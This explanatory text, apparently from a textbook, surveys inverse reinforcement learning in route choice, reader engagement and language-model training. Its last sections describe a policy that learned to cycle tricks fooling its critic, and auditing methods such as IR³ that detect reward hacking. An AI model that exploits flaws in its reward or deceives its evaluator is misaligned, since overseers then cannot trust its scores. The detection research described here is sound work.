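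In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) fitted rewards to roads worldwide, using trips by people who had the app's navigation running. They trained on 110 million trips and tested on 10 million from other dates in the same two weeks. The average car trip was 9.7 km and crossed about 100 road segments. The features included each segment's length, surface, speed limit, road type and predicted travel time. As in the Pittsburgh taxi study, the model treated the outcome of every turn as certain.

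Learning a reward instead of a policy was practical for Google because it can compute the rewards for the whole map once, store them, and answer each request with a fast search for the highest-reward route. A policy would have to run again at every step of every requested route.

The difficulty was the normalising constant $Z$. The road graph has about 200 million states, and each destination needs its own set of soft values. The researchers reduced the work in four ways:

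1. They divided the world into regions, each with its own reward model, and assigned every trip to one region. No single calculation then has to cover the whole map.

2. They merged each segment that has only one exit with the segment after it, and split junctions with unusually many exits, which had forced the program to reserve extra memory for every junction. In a test area, these changes made training 2.7 times as fast and left accuracy almost unchanged.

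3. They started from a better guess. The original algorithm starts from the destination, and each sweep extends the known routes by one segment. The new version first finds the best single route from every segment with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method. That route's return is already close to the soft value, so training ran 16% faster.

4. They stopped after $H$ sweeps. The model then adds up all the ways of driving the next $H$ segments, and assumes that the driver takes the best single route from there.

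The method is named after its last step, *receding horizon inverse planning* (RHIP). With $H = 10$, RHIP trained 70% faster than full MaxEnt IRL and predicted routes slightly better, so the final model approximates $Z$ instead of computing it exactly.

Stopping early distorts the route probabilities. With $H = 1$, RHIP is the kind of junction-by-junction model that gave three equally good routes 50%, 25% and 25% of the traffic. With $H = 2$, it gives each route a third, because the second sweep counts both branches of the shared street. With $H = 10$, the distortion remains only where routes divide more than about ten segments ahead.

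A fixed horizon also prevents loops from making $Z$ infinite. Barnes and colleagues prove that, without a fixed horizon, $Z$ is finite if the largest eigenvalue of a certain matrix is below 1 and infinite if it is above 1. The matrix contains the exponential of each move's reward, with the destination left out. In the earlier example of two side streets leading back to a junction, the corresponding number was 1.21. Full MaxEnt IRL had this problem during training when rewards came close to zero. RHIP avoids it by adding up only a fixed number of steps.

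### What "route quality" measures

The 16–24% improvement in route quality mentioned earlier is the relative increase in the share of test trips for which the model's highest-reward route exactly matches the driven route. The baseline was a hand-tuned rule that combined travel time with penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For cars worldwide, the share rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, or about 16%. The 24% figure is for mopeds and scooters in only nine metropolitan areas, where the share rose from 44.8% to 55.6%.

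Exact matching counts a whole route as wrong if one side street differs. A more lenient measure divides the number of segments the two routes share by the number that appear in either. For cars worldwide, this measure rose from 69% to 72%.

The results for cars in the nine areas show where the improvement came from. The last column is the average negative log probability of the driven route, so lower values are better.

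| Reward | Parameters worldwide | Exact matches | Negative log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | – | 40.3% | – |
| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | – | 42.7% | – |
| Linear in the features | 3,900 | 45.5% | 3.9 |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% | 3.6 |
| A separate weight for every link in the road graph | 360 million | 49.3% | 26.7 |
| Neural network plus separate weights | 360 million | 50.3% | 2.9 |

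The separate weights contributed more than the neural network did, and some of the largest ones correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. The model learned a large bonus for that stretch, which cancelled the penalty for private roads. In Spokane, it learned a large penalty for a link that the map wrongly showed as drivable. These weights improve the app's directions, but they don't measure people's preferences.

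A reward with a separate weight for each road also can't be applied to a road that has not been built, so it lacks the main advantage of a reward over a copied policy. On its own, this kind of reward gave very poor probabilities, even though the route it ranked as most likely was often right. Poor probabilities matter little for an app that shows one route, but a planner forecasting traffic would need accurate ones.

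The linear model comes closest to describing what drivers want because it applies the same few features to every road in a region. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their model will learn some rewards that do not reflect users' true preferences. The study provides strong evidence that IRL can predict routes at this scale, but much weaker evidence about drivers' motives.

### Taxi routes in Shanghai

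Zhao and Liang (2022), in *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, applied AIRL to a much smaller network of 712 road segments. They took GPS traces from 10,609 taxis over six days in April 2015 and kept the 24,470 trips that carried a passenger, covered at least 15 segments and repeated none.

With the original form of AIRL, simulated taxis took very long routes or drove in circles because the reward did not depend on where the passenger was going. Zhao and Liang therefore made the reward, the policy and the shaping term depend on information about the destination, such as the remaining distance and the number of turns on the shortest path.

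One measure of success was *edit distance*, the number of segments to add, remove or replace to turn the predicted route into a real one, divided by the real route's length. With 10,000 training trips, AIRL averaged 0.228 with the destination features and 0.829 without them. The measure is lenient because it compares each prediction with the most similar recorded trip between the same two places. For one pair of places, the data contained 59 trips along 12 different routes.

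AIRL did better than GAIL, behavioural cloning and the standard models from transport research, most clearly when data were scarce. For destinations absent from the training data, AIRL beat the standard models with only 100 training trips, whereas behavioural cloning did much worse than they did. With 10,000 trips, behavioural cloning performed about as well as AIRL. Training AIRL on 10,000 trips took five hours, compared with four minutes for a linear model closely related to MaxEnt IRL.

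To interpret the learned reward, Zhao and Liang calculated *Shapley values*, which divide a model's output among its inputs according to how the output changes when each is missing. Remaining distance had by far the largest effect, and they concluded that travellers prefer shorter routes. That is very plausible, but the Shapley values are poor evidence for it. The reward $g$ depends on the action, so we can move shaping terms between $g$ and $h$. If $\Phi$ is minus $k$ times the remaining distance, then for any $k$ we can add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to $g$ and subtract $\Phi$ from $h$ without changing the score $f$. The demonstrations therefore cannot determine how much distance matters in $g$.

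The reward also favoured main roads and penalised turns, left turns more than right. The features did not include travel time. As Zhao and Liang point out, main roads are faster, and a left turn in Shanghai usually means a longer wait. The drivers may want to arrive sooner. If so, a new traffic light that made left turns quick would remove most of their apparent dislike of left turns.

Zhao and Liang also predicted routes with one road closed. They recalculated the features for the new map and ran the already trained models. The predicted detours looked sensible, but no recordings existed to check them against. The test is also weak evidence about the reward, because the detours came from AIRL's policy and not from a new agent planning with the reward.

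Liang and colleagues, including Zhao, later worked on making such networks easier to interpret, using the Singapore activity survey instead of the taxi data. Their surrogate, the simple weighted-sum model described earlier, learned from both the activity each person chose and the probabilities that the AIRL policy gave to all the activities. The probabilities add information because a record shows only that someone went home at six, while the policy might give going home a probability of 60% and shopping 35%. A surrogate fitted to the taxi data would also summarise the policy, so its weight for left turns would partly reflect where those turns led.

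### Readers who can leave

Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026), in *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content*, studied 15 months of reading and payment records from a platform that publishes fiction in instalments. A reader can pay for the next episode, wait for free access or give up on the story. The researchers used AIRL with a reward that depends on the reader's action and the text of the episodes, which a neural network can take as input.

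An action-dependent reward normally leaves the shaping term undetermined. Rawat and Rust explain how Lee and colleagues fixed it with an anchor: leaving earns nothing, and nothing follows it. In AIRL's notation, $g(s, \text{leave}) = 0$, and $h = 0$ in the state after leaving. At the end of training, $f$ equals the log of the choice probability, so

$$\log\pi(\text{leave} \mid s) = 0 + \gamma \cdot 0 - h(s), \quad\text{that is,}\quad h(s) = -\log\pi(\text{leave} \mid s).$$

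The rarer it is for readers to leave at some point, the more they must value going on. If reading leads from $s$ to $s'$, its reward follows by substitution:

$$g(s, \text{read}) = \log\pi(\text{read} \mid s) + h(s) - \gamma h(s').$$

Suppose, for simplicity, that readers can only read or leave, and that $\gamma = 0.95$. Before episode 10, 5% leave; before episode 11, 2% do. Then $h$ is 3.00 before episode 10 and 3.91 before episode 11, and the reward for reading episode 10 is

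$$-0.05 + 3.00 - 0.95 \times 3.91 = -0.77.$$

The inferred reward suggests that episode 10 is weak and that people read it to reach later episodes, whereas a policy copied from readers' behaviour would show only that 95% of them keep reading.

This conclusion depends on the anchor, which sets the payoff for leaving at 0. If episode 10 ends on a cliffhanger, leaving just afterwards might be unpleasant and worth −1 instead. The value of being about to read episode 11 is then 2.91, and the reward for reading episode 10 becomes +0.18, so we would infer from the same records that the episode is good. Zero is a natural starting point, but stories are often written to make leaving harder at some moments than at others.

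Lee and colleagues used their model to simulate changes in pricing. Free access could increase a reader's later purchases, because it kept people who were willing to pay reading through weaker episodes. Charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving weaker ones free raised revenue without reducing overall reading. Longer or shorter waits could make readers more likely to pay.

As with the Danish car tax, the predictions about prices hold whatever the payoff from leaving is, provided the researchers know how much readers value a unit of money. The predictions about waits depend on that payoff, because changing the wait changes the dynamics.

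econirl's *AIRL-Het*, the documentation for a software version of the method, reports the same difference in tests on simulated readers whose true rewards were known. Planning with the learned reward led to a loss of at most 0.014 after a change in rewards and at most 0.119 after a change in dynamics.

In *Pay Now or Wait to Unlock?*, Lee, Kumar and Sudhir used a natural experiment to study cuts in waiting time across 10,000 series and more than a million users of an American fiction platform. Shorter waits increased reading substantially. Moderate cuts could raise revenue, but drastic ones could reduce paid reading, except in some series where loyal readers paid more. Stronger cliffhangers limited this loss. The experiment supports the idea that waits and content jointly affect payment, but it does not test the simulated prices for individual episodes.

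A model that correctly predicts what people will read and pay for may still not measure what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models people with inconsistent preferences, who may spend a long time on a platform and get very little from it. In that model, changes to the platform can steadily raise engagement until users abruptly quit. Under the reward fitted to fiction readers, a night of compulsive reading counts as evidence of enjoyment. A follow-up question, such as whether they were glad to have read the last five episodes, would help distinguish compulsion from enjoyment.

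### Who gets recorded

Each study describes only the people and trips that remain after filtering. Barnes and colleagues removed trips with loops and unusually long trips, which is sensible when many of them are GPS errors. But this also removes trips by people who drive for pleasure, so the learned reward cannot include a preference for scenic detours. The data also omit people who know the way and drive without navigation.

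Zhao and Liang left out trips of fewer than 15 segments because about 80% of them followed the shortest path and the models hardly differed. Their accuracy figures therefore apply to trips of roughly 3 km or more. The drivers were also carrying passengers, so a route may reflect the passenger's instructions or the fare as well as the driver's preferences.

### Choices that the app suggested

Navigation apps usually recommend a route before the driver sets off. Suppose two routes are equally good and the app always recommends the first. If 60% of drivers follow any recommendation and the rest split evenly, the first route gets 80% of the trips. MaxEnt IRL would infer that the first route is better by $\log(80/20) = 1.39$ units, or 2.9 minutes of driving at the earlier weight of 0.482 per minute. An app that used this reward would keep recommending the first route, and its next set of records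 would seem to confirm the choice.

Testing on more trips from the same app does not reveal the error, because drivers follow recommendations in those trips too. Recording the app's recommendations and varying them when routes are nearly equal can correct it. If the app recommended each route half the time, drivers would take the first on 80% of the mornings when the app recommended it and on 20% of the others. A model with "recommended" as a feature would then estimate a weight of 1.39 for that feature and no difference in preference between the routes. The published accuracy figures for Google Maps do not separate drivers who followed a suggestion from those who rejected one, although the second group's choices reveal more about preferences.

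### Different people in one reward

Fitting one reward to data pooled from many people can produce a preference that none of them has. Suppose half the readers of a serial are fans, who have a 2% chance of quitting before each episode, and half are casual readers, who have a 20% chance. At the start, 11% of all readers quit. After ten episodes, 88% of the remaining readers are fans, and only 4% of those remaining quit before the next episode. With a single reward fitted to everyone, the estimated value of continuing would rise from 2.2 to 3.2, as if the story had improved, even though only the mix of readers has changed.

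Lee and colleagues fitted a separate reward to each of several groups of readers without knowing in advance who belonged to which. Their method uses each reader's choices to estimate the probability that the reader belongs to each group, refits every group's reward with readers weighted by those probabilities, and repeats both steps. If one group pays for 60% of episodes and the other for 10%, a single payment multiplies the odds that a reader belongs to the first group by six. Paying for three episodes out of five multiplies them by 43, so the method needs several choices from each person. Two groups, which the researchers call "Pay & Read" and "Wait & Read", accounted for most of the reading and nearly all the purchases.

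Pooling also distorts forecasts. For example, two equally common kinds of commuter might take the coast road on 90% and 10% of mornings, an average of 50%. If roadworks lower the road's value by 1 unit for everyone, the first group's share falls to 77% and the second group's to 4%, an average of 40%. A pooled model predicts a larger fall, to 27%, because it misses the strong preferences that most people had to begin with.

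The Google Maps study separated regions and vehicle types but not individuals. Reward models trained in one region did worse in others, which could reflect local tastes or local errors in the map. Zhao and Liang learned a profile for each of the 50 drivers with the most trips. With these profiles, edit distance fell from 0.245 to 0.223, and the model typically made the real route 1.4 times as probable. This improvement is modest, and it would probably be smaller for drivers with only a few recorded trips.

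Fitting separate rewards to individuals or groups does not always improve predictions. When Vaidheeswaran and colleagues added a hidden preference for each ship to their Arctic model, its predictions for new ships became 16.5% worse. The apparent differences between captains mostly reflected the route, the ice and the type of ship. By contrast, Islam predicted students' study decisions better after grouping them by inferred reward, and better still in other experiments that let the reward change during a session. An analyst should therefore add the recorded circumstances to a shared reward first, and keep separate groups only if they improve predictions for people not used in the fitting.

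## Inferring rewards from written demonstrations for language models

Written answers can also serve as demonstrations. Developers commonly train a language model on example answers by *supervised fine-tuning*, which raises the probability that the model assigns to each word of the examples. This is behavioural cloning applied to text. Some researchers now also try to infer a reward from the examples. That reward could be used to train the model on its own attempts, rank its answers or locate mistakes in its reasoning.

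### Writing as a series of decisions

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of one) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The dynamics append that token, so they are known and deterministic. A special token ends the text. The policy is the model itself, which computes a probability for every possible next token. The difficulty is the number of states, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ possible texts of 100 tokens.

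With $\gamma = 1$ and a soft value of zero for finished texts, the soft Bellman equations become

$$\log\pi(a \mid s) = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s).$$

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, use this relation to prove that fine-tuning is a form of IRL. They start from IQ-Learn, the method that learns only the function $Q$. Without a penalty on the reward, IQ-Learn maximises the average over the demonstrations of

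$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big] - V(s_0).$$

Each bracket is the reward that $Q$ implies for one token, and $V(s_0)$ is $\log Z$, so this is the maximum-entropy log-likelihood again. Pairing each $V(s_t)$ with the token chosen at $s_t$ gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)\big] - V(s_T) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log\pi(a_t \mid s_t),$$

because $V(s_T) = 0$. The right-hand side is exactly what fine-tuning maximises. Anyone who fine-tunes a model has therefore also fitted a reward, and $r = \log\pi$ is one version of it.

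Many different token-level rewards can explain the same written demonstrations. Suppose a secretary begins 80% of her letters with "Dear" and follows it with "Madam" half the time. The log-probability of "Dear Madam" is then −0.92. One reward function assigns −0.22 to "Dear" and −0.69 to "Madam", while another assigns 0 to "Dear" and −0.92 to "Madam". Both reproduce her letters exactly. Her letters determine the total reward for a finished text, up to a constant for each prompt, but not how that total is divided among the tokens.

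Li and colleagues nevertheless want a reward for each token, to use in further training. Log-probabilities are never positive, so adding them up favours short answers. They therefore subtract the log-probability under a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \log\pi(a \mid s) - \log\pi_{\text{half}}(a \mid s).$$

A token whose probability rose from 10% to 20% in the second half of fine-tuning gets a reward of 0.69. Training on this reward pushes the model further in the direction it was already moving. Li and colleagues tried this further training on four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, with 100,000 demonstrations, and it consistently improved on fine-tuning alone. In one wrong solution to an overtime-pay problem, the reward was low at the mistaken number, which suggests the reward can help find errors. However, the reward compares the fine-tuned model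 with a copy saved halfway through fine-tuning, so a different saved copy would give different rewards.

The paper also proves that the reward error is at most proportional to the policy error. That proof requires a strongly convex penalty on rewards, but the equivalence with fine-tuning is derived without one, so the two results apply to different cases.

### Why AIRL's guarantee does not carry over

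AIRL's guarantee for state-only rewards requires a chain of links between all the states, where two states are linked if both can be reached in one step from the same state. Text generation doesn't meet this condition. Each text has only one predecessor, the same text without its last token, so two texts are linked only if they are identical up to the last token. For example, "Dear Madam" is linked to "Dear Anna", but no chain connects it to "Dear" or "Hi".

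As a result, almost any reward fits. At the end of training, AIRL's reward part $g$ and shaping part $h$ must satisfy

$$g(s) + h(s') - h(s) = \log\pi_E(a \mid s).$$

Any $g$ can give a perfect fit if $h$ is set to 0 at the prompt and computed one token at a time as $h(s') = h(s) + \log\pi_E(a \mid s) - g(s)$. On a road map, two routes to the same junction could require different values of $h$ there, but a text can be reached in only one way, so no conflict arises. Even $g = 0$ everywhere fits perfectly, with $h$ equal to the log-probability of the text so far. AIRL keeps $g$ and discards $h$, so in that case it would discard everything it had learned.

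Fixing $h = 0$ for every finished text removes this freedom, provided that the writer might stop after any token. If $s'$ extends $s$ by the token $a$, then

$$g(s') = \log\pi_E(a \mid s) - \log\pi_E(\text{end} \mid s) + \log\pi_E(\text{end} \mid s').$$

Only the reward at the prompt remains free, and it does not affect any choice. However, this formula gives a perfectly fitting reward for any writer. The state includes the last token, so a "state-only" reward can still depend on the action, and unlike on a road map, the data provide no test of the assumption. Any real restriction must come from the network, which scores all texts with the same parameters.

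### Learning from worked solutions

Existing adversarial methods for language models omit the split into $g$ and $h$. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) trained a discriminator on worked solutions, called *reasoning traces*. Unusually, the positive examples include both the demonstrations and any of the model's own traces that reach the same final answer. The negative examples are the model's other traces, along with demonstrations containing deliberately inserted errors. Their method, R-AIRL, uses AIRL's formula to turn the discriminator's output into a reward at every token, at every fifteenth token or only at the last one.

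The researchers tested three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on school mathematics, medical questions and a broad academic test. When R-AIRL gave a reward only at the last token, it did better than fine-tuning in seven of the nine combinations of model and test, though some of the differences were smaller than the margin of error. RL with a *verifier*, a program that checks the final answer, did better than R-AIRL in all nine. Rewarding every token was less stable. On school mathematics, one model trained this way had an accuracy of 38.4%, compared with 70.1% after fine-tuning.

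Fanconi and colleagues also used the learned reward to pick the best of 16 sampled answers. This beat picking at random in 26 of 27 settings, usually by a few percentage points. The largest gain was 17.4 points, but it raised the same unstable model to only 55.7%. Rewards learned with two other models also improved the choice among a third model's answers in all 18 tests, including tests on different subjects.

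To test whether the reward could locate errors, researchers changed one number or operator in a correct solution and looked for the sharpest fall in reward. For the best model, this fall came within seven tokens of the error 86.1% of the time, but chance alone would give 56%. Computing the reward at every token gave stronger evidence: for the same model, the fall came within one token of the error 65.8% of the time, against about 12% by chance. The inserted errors resembled those in the discriminator's training data, so natural mistakes may be harder to find.

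*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapted guided cost learning instead. It used the model's own solutions as samples and four solutions to each problem by Claude 3.7 Sonnet as demonstrations. In the main experiments, the model also received a reward for correct answers, weighted 10 to 20 times as heavily as the learned reward, and its correct solutions counted as further demonstrations.

Adding the learned reward raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 31.7% to 33.5% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 38.4% to 41.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model. Most of the smaller model's gain came from one competition, where a difference of 6.7 points is two problems out of 30. When Wu and colleagues averaged over 16 sampled answers to each problem, the lead over the best alternative was only 0.7 to 1.0 points.

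A retraining test is better evidence that the reward is useful in its own right. The researchers froze the reward and used it to train a new model on other mathematics problems. They added a penalty for badly formatted answers but no separate reward for correct ones. The new model did about as well as one trained with a verifier.

### Learning from answers alone

Most written records contain an answer but not the reasoning behind it. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) used such records to train a model to reason, with a method called RARO. One language model acts as both policy and critic. The policy reasons and then answers a question. The critic compares that answer with the demonstrated one and either says which is the demonstration or declares a tie. The critic gets a reward of 1 for identifying the demonstration, the policy gets 1 when the critic picks the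 policy's answer instead, and both get a smaller reward for a tie. Without ties, the critic would have to guess between two equally good answers, which would make the policy's reward mostly noise.

On Countdown, where the task is to combine four given numbers into an expression equal to 24, RARO reached 54.4%, compared with 40.7% for fine-tuning and 57.7% for RL with a verifier. RARO trailed RL with a verifier by more on harder mathematics. In poetry, where no verifier exists, the largest model's poems beat the reference poems in 25.0% of comparisons after RARO training, compared with 5.9% after fine-tuning. GPT-5 judged these comparisons, so the win rates reflect its preferences.

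The policy also learned to cycle through a fixed set of tricks that fooled the critic. Showing the critic old answers as well as new ones reduced this cycling. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the critic may prefer very different answers at different points in training, and that stable criteria are hard to extract from it. RARO therefore improves the policy but may not produce a reward that anyone could reuse or inspect.

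*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate judge that can be much larger than the policy. Its method, reinforced adversarial learning (RAL), trains the judge to estimate the probability that a single answer is a reference answer, and uses that probability as the policy's reward. The judge is not shown the policy's reasoning. After a warm-up, training skips most updates to the judge whenever it becomes too accurate, which avoids the common problem of an overpowering discriminator.

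RAL reached 94.9% accuracy on multiplying four-digit numbers, while fine-tuning on the same products reached only 0.5%, presumably because the references contain no intermediate steps. On a programming version of Countdown, accuracy was 71.8% with a judge of 1.7 billion parameters and 87.8% with one of 32 billion. RAL matched or beat RL with a verifier on all three tasks that had one, although it trained for longer. Fine-tuning did better on deriving chemical formulas from a text notation for molecules, with 94.5% against RAL's 81.6%.

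The table compares what the four methods need and gives one result for each. The models and tasks differ between rows, so the percentages can be compared only within a row.

| Method | Demonstrations | Other supervision | Task | Fine-tuning | Method's result | RL with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-AIRL | Reasoning and answers | Match with the demonstrated answer; inserted errors | School mathematics | 70.1% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
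| rePIRL | Reasoning and answers | Checks of correctness | Five mathematics tests | 25.7% | 41.6% | 38.4% |
| RARO | Answers | None | Harder mathematics | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| RAL | Answers | None | Multiplication | 0.5% | 94.9% | 93.8% |

R-AIRL has no separate verifier, but when answers are numbers or multiple-choice options, comparing them with a correct demonstration is equivalent to verifying them. RARO and RAL are purer tests of learning from demonstrations.

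### Style, correctness and purpose

A discriminator can use anything that distinguishes the demonstrations from the model's output. When Fanconi and colleagues trained one only to separate the two sources, its reward had a correlation of only 0.18 with correctness, and the language model trained on it got 31% of school mathematics problems right. Labelling the traces by whether their final answers were correct raised these figures to 0.47 and 56%. This is reasonable in mathematics, where the goal is almost always a correct answer, but it means that the researchers chose the goal themselves instead of inferring it from the demonstrations.

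Open-ended writing is a harder case. Bou and colleagues trained a model to write abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, given only the title. Evaluators who had or were studying for a biomedical PhD saw a real abstract beside a generated one and mistook the real one for the generated one 55% of the time, about the same as guessing. A panel of five language models made this mistake only 35% of the time, so there were still detectable differences between the real and generated abstracts.

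The generated abstracts cited preliminary findings, proposed experiments and considered alternative explanations, but the findings were invented because no research had been done. A scientist writing such an abstract wants to describe a real project and get it funded. The judge could learn what successful abstracts look like, but it could not reward accuracy because it had no access to the project. The researchers suggest giving real results to both the model and the judge, so that the reward could depend on whether the abstract matches the results.

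Even a perfect fit would omit some of what writers care about. RARO's derivation assumes that demonstrated answers follow

$$p_E(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta),$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer, $\pi_0$ the model before this training and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. So, up to a constant for each question, $r = \beta\log(p_E/\pi_0)$. If support staff apologise in 90% of their replies to a complaint and the original model already does the same, the reward for apologising is zero, however much the staff care about it. The reward measures how the writers differ from a particular model.

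Language models wrote many of the demonstrations in these studies, including rePIRL's solutions (Claude), RARO's Countdown answers (GPT-5), and R-AIRL's medical and academic traces. Those results concern the transfer of skill from one model to another. The human-written examples, such as school mathematics solutions and grant abstracts, are more relevant to human intent, but none of the studies compared the learned reward with what the writers said they were trying to do.

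Such a comparison could separate purpose from style. A doctor's letter might leave out survival statistics because the patient asked not to see them, or because the doctor ran out of time. A judge trained on the letters would reward the omission in both cases.

### Inferring what a trained model is pursuing

Researchers can also treat a trained language model as the demonstrator and try to recover the reward it was trained on. An advantage over studying people is that researchers who trained the model themselves know the true reward.

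Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, inferred a reward from written demonstrations using two small language models, of 70 million and 410 million parameters. They first trained the models with reinforcement learning to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then fitted a new reward, a weighted sum of the language model's internal features, to score non-toxic text above toxic text by a margin.

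The recovered rewards classified held-out sentences as toxic or non-toxic with accuracies of 84.2% and 88.5%, measured against toxicity labels rather than the original reward. They matched the labels slightly better than the original reward did, so they cannot be exact copies of it. The training examples were a balanced set of toxic and non-toxic sentences, so the choice of data already singled out toxicity as the distinction to learn. Recovering the reward would be harder for an auditor who did not already suspect that toxicity mattered.

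Joselowitz and colleagues also trained new models on the recovered rewards. The table shows how often each model produced toxic text on a standard set of prompts.

| Model | Before RL | Original reward | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

For the smaller model, the recovered reward worked about as well as the original. The result for the larger model is less informative because the original reward had barely changed its behaviour.

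Several different rewards explained the smaller model about equally well. The researchers saved a version of the reward after each of 60 training passes. Eight had F1 scores above 0.80 (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of true cases found), but the sizes of their rewards differed. Some penalised toxic text heavily, while others mainly gave high rewards to non-toxic text. Adding a constant to every score is harmless, but widening the gap between toxic and non-toxic text changes how much usefulness a new model would give up to avoid an insult.

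Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits the application. That makes sense for training a new model, but choosing a convenient version does not help an auditor find out what the existing model was trained to do.

*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) takes a Bayesian approach, which reports a distribution over rewards instead of choosing one. It starts with a prior over the reward weights $\theta$ and updates it with pairs of outputs, where $y^+$ is the preferred one:

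$$P(\theta \mid \text{data}) \propto P(\theta)\prod_i \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(R_\theta(y_i^-) - R_\theta(y_i^+)\big)}.$$

A wide distribution means many rewards fit the outputs. The audit next checks whether the stated uncertainty is trustworthy, then tests the inferred reward by its effect on a policy.

Suppose, for example, that a reward has one weight for insults and another for swearing, each with a prior standard deviation of 1, and that the two always occur together in equal amounts. Only the sum of the weights can be inferred from the outputs. Even with unlimited data, the standard deviation of each weight falls only to 0.71, so the audit correctly shows that the outputs are not enough to determine which of the two the model avoids.

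The exact calculation usually takes too much computation for a language model, so *The Alignment Auditor* fits a simpler distribution to the posterior. If this distribution treated the two weights as independent, it would shrink towards zero width in this example and imply near-certainty about both. The width also doesn't reflect errors in the choice model, which can move the whole distribution to the wrong place without widening it.

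*IR³* (2026) looks for a more specific fault, *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward was defined. It reconstructs the tuned model's objective as a separate reward network, then searches that network for features associated with hacking so that developers can target them for repair. A separate network is easier to analyze than the model's own log-probabilities, but it is still only one of the rewards that fit the model's behavior. An auditor who finds a suspicious feature, such as a bonus for confident wording, can test it with questions whose honest answer is "I don't know". As another check, Murthy and colleagues suggest comparing recovered rewards with cognitive models of how people infer goals from what others say and do.
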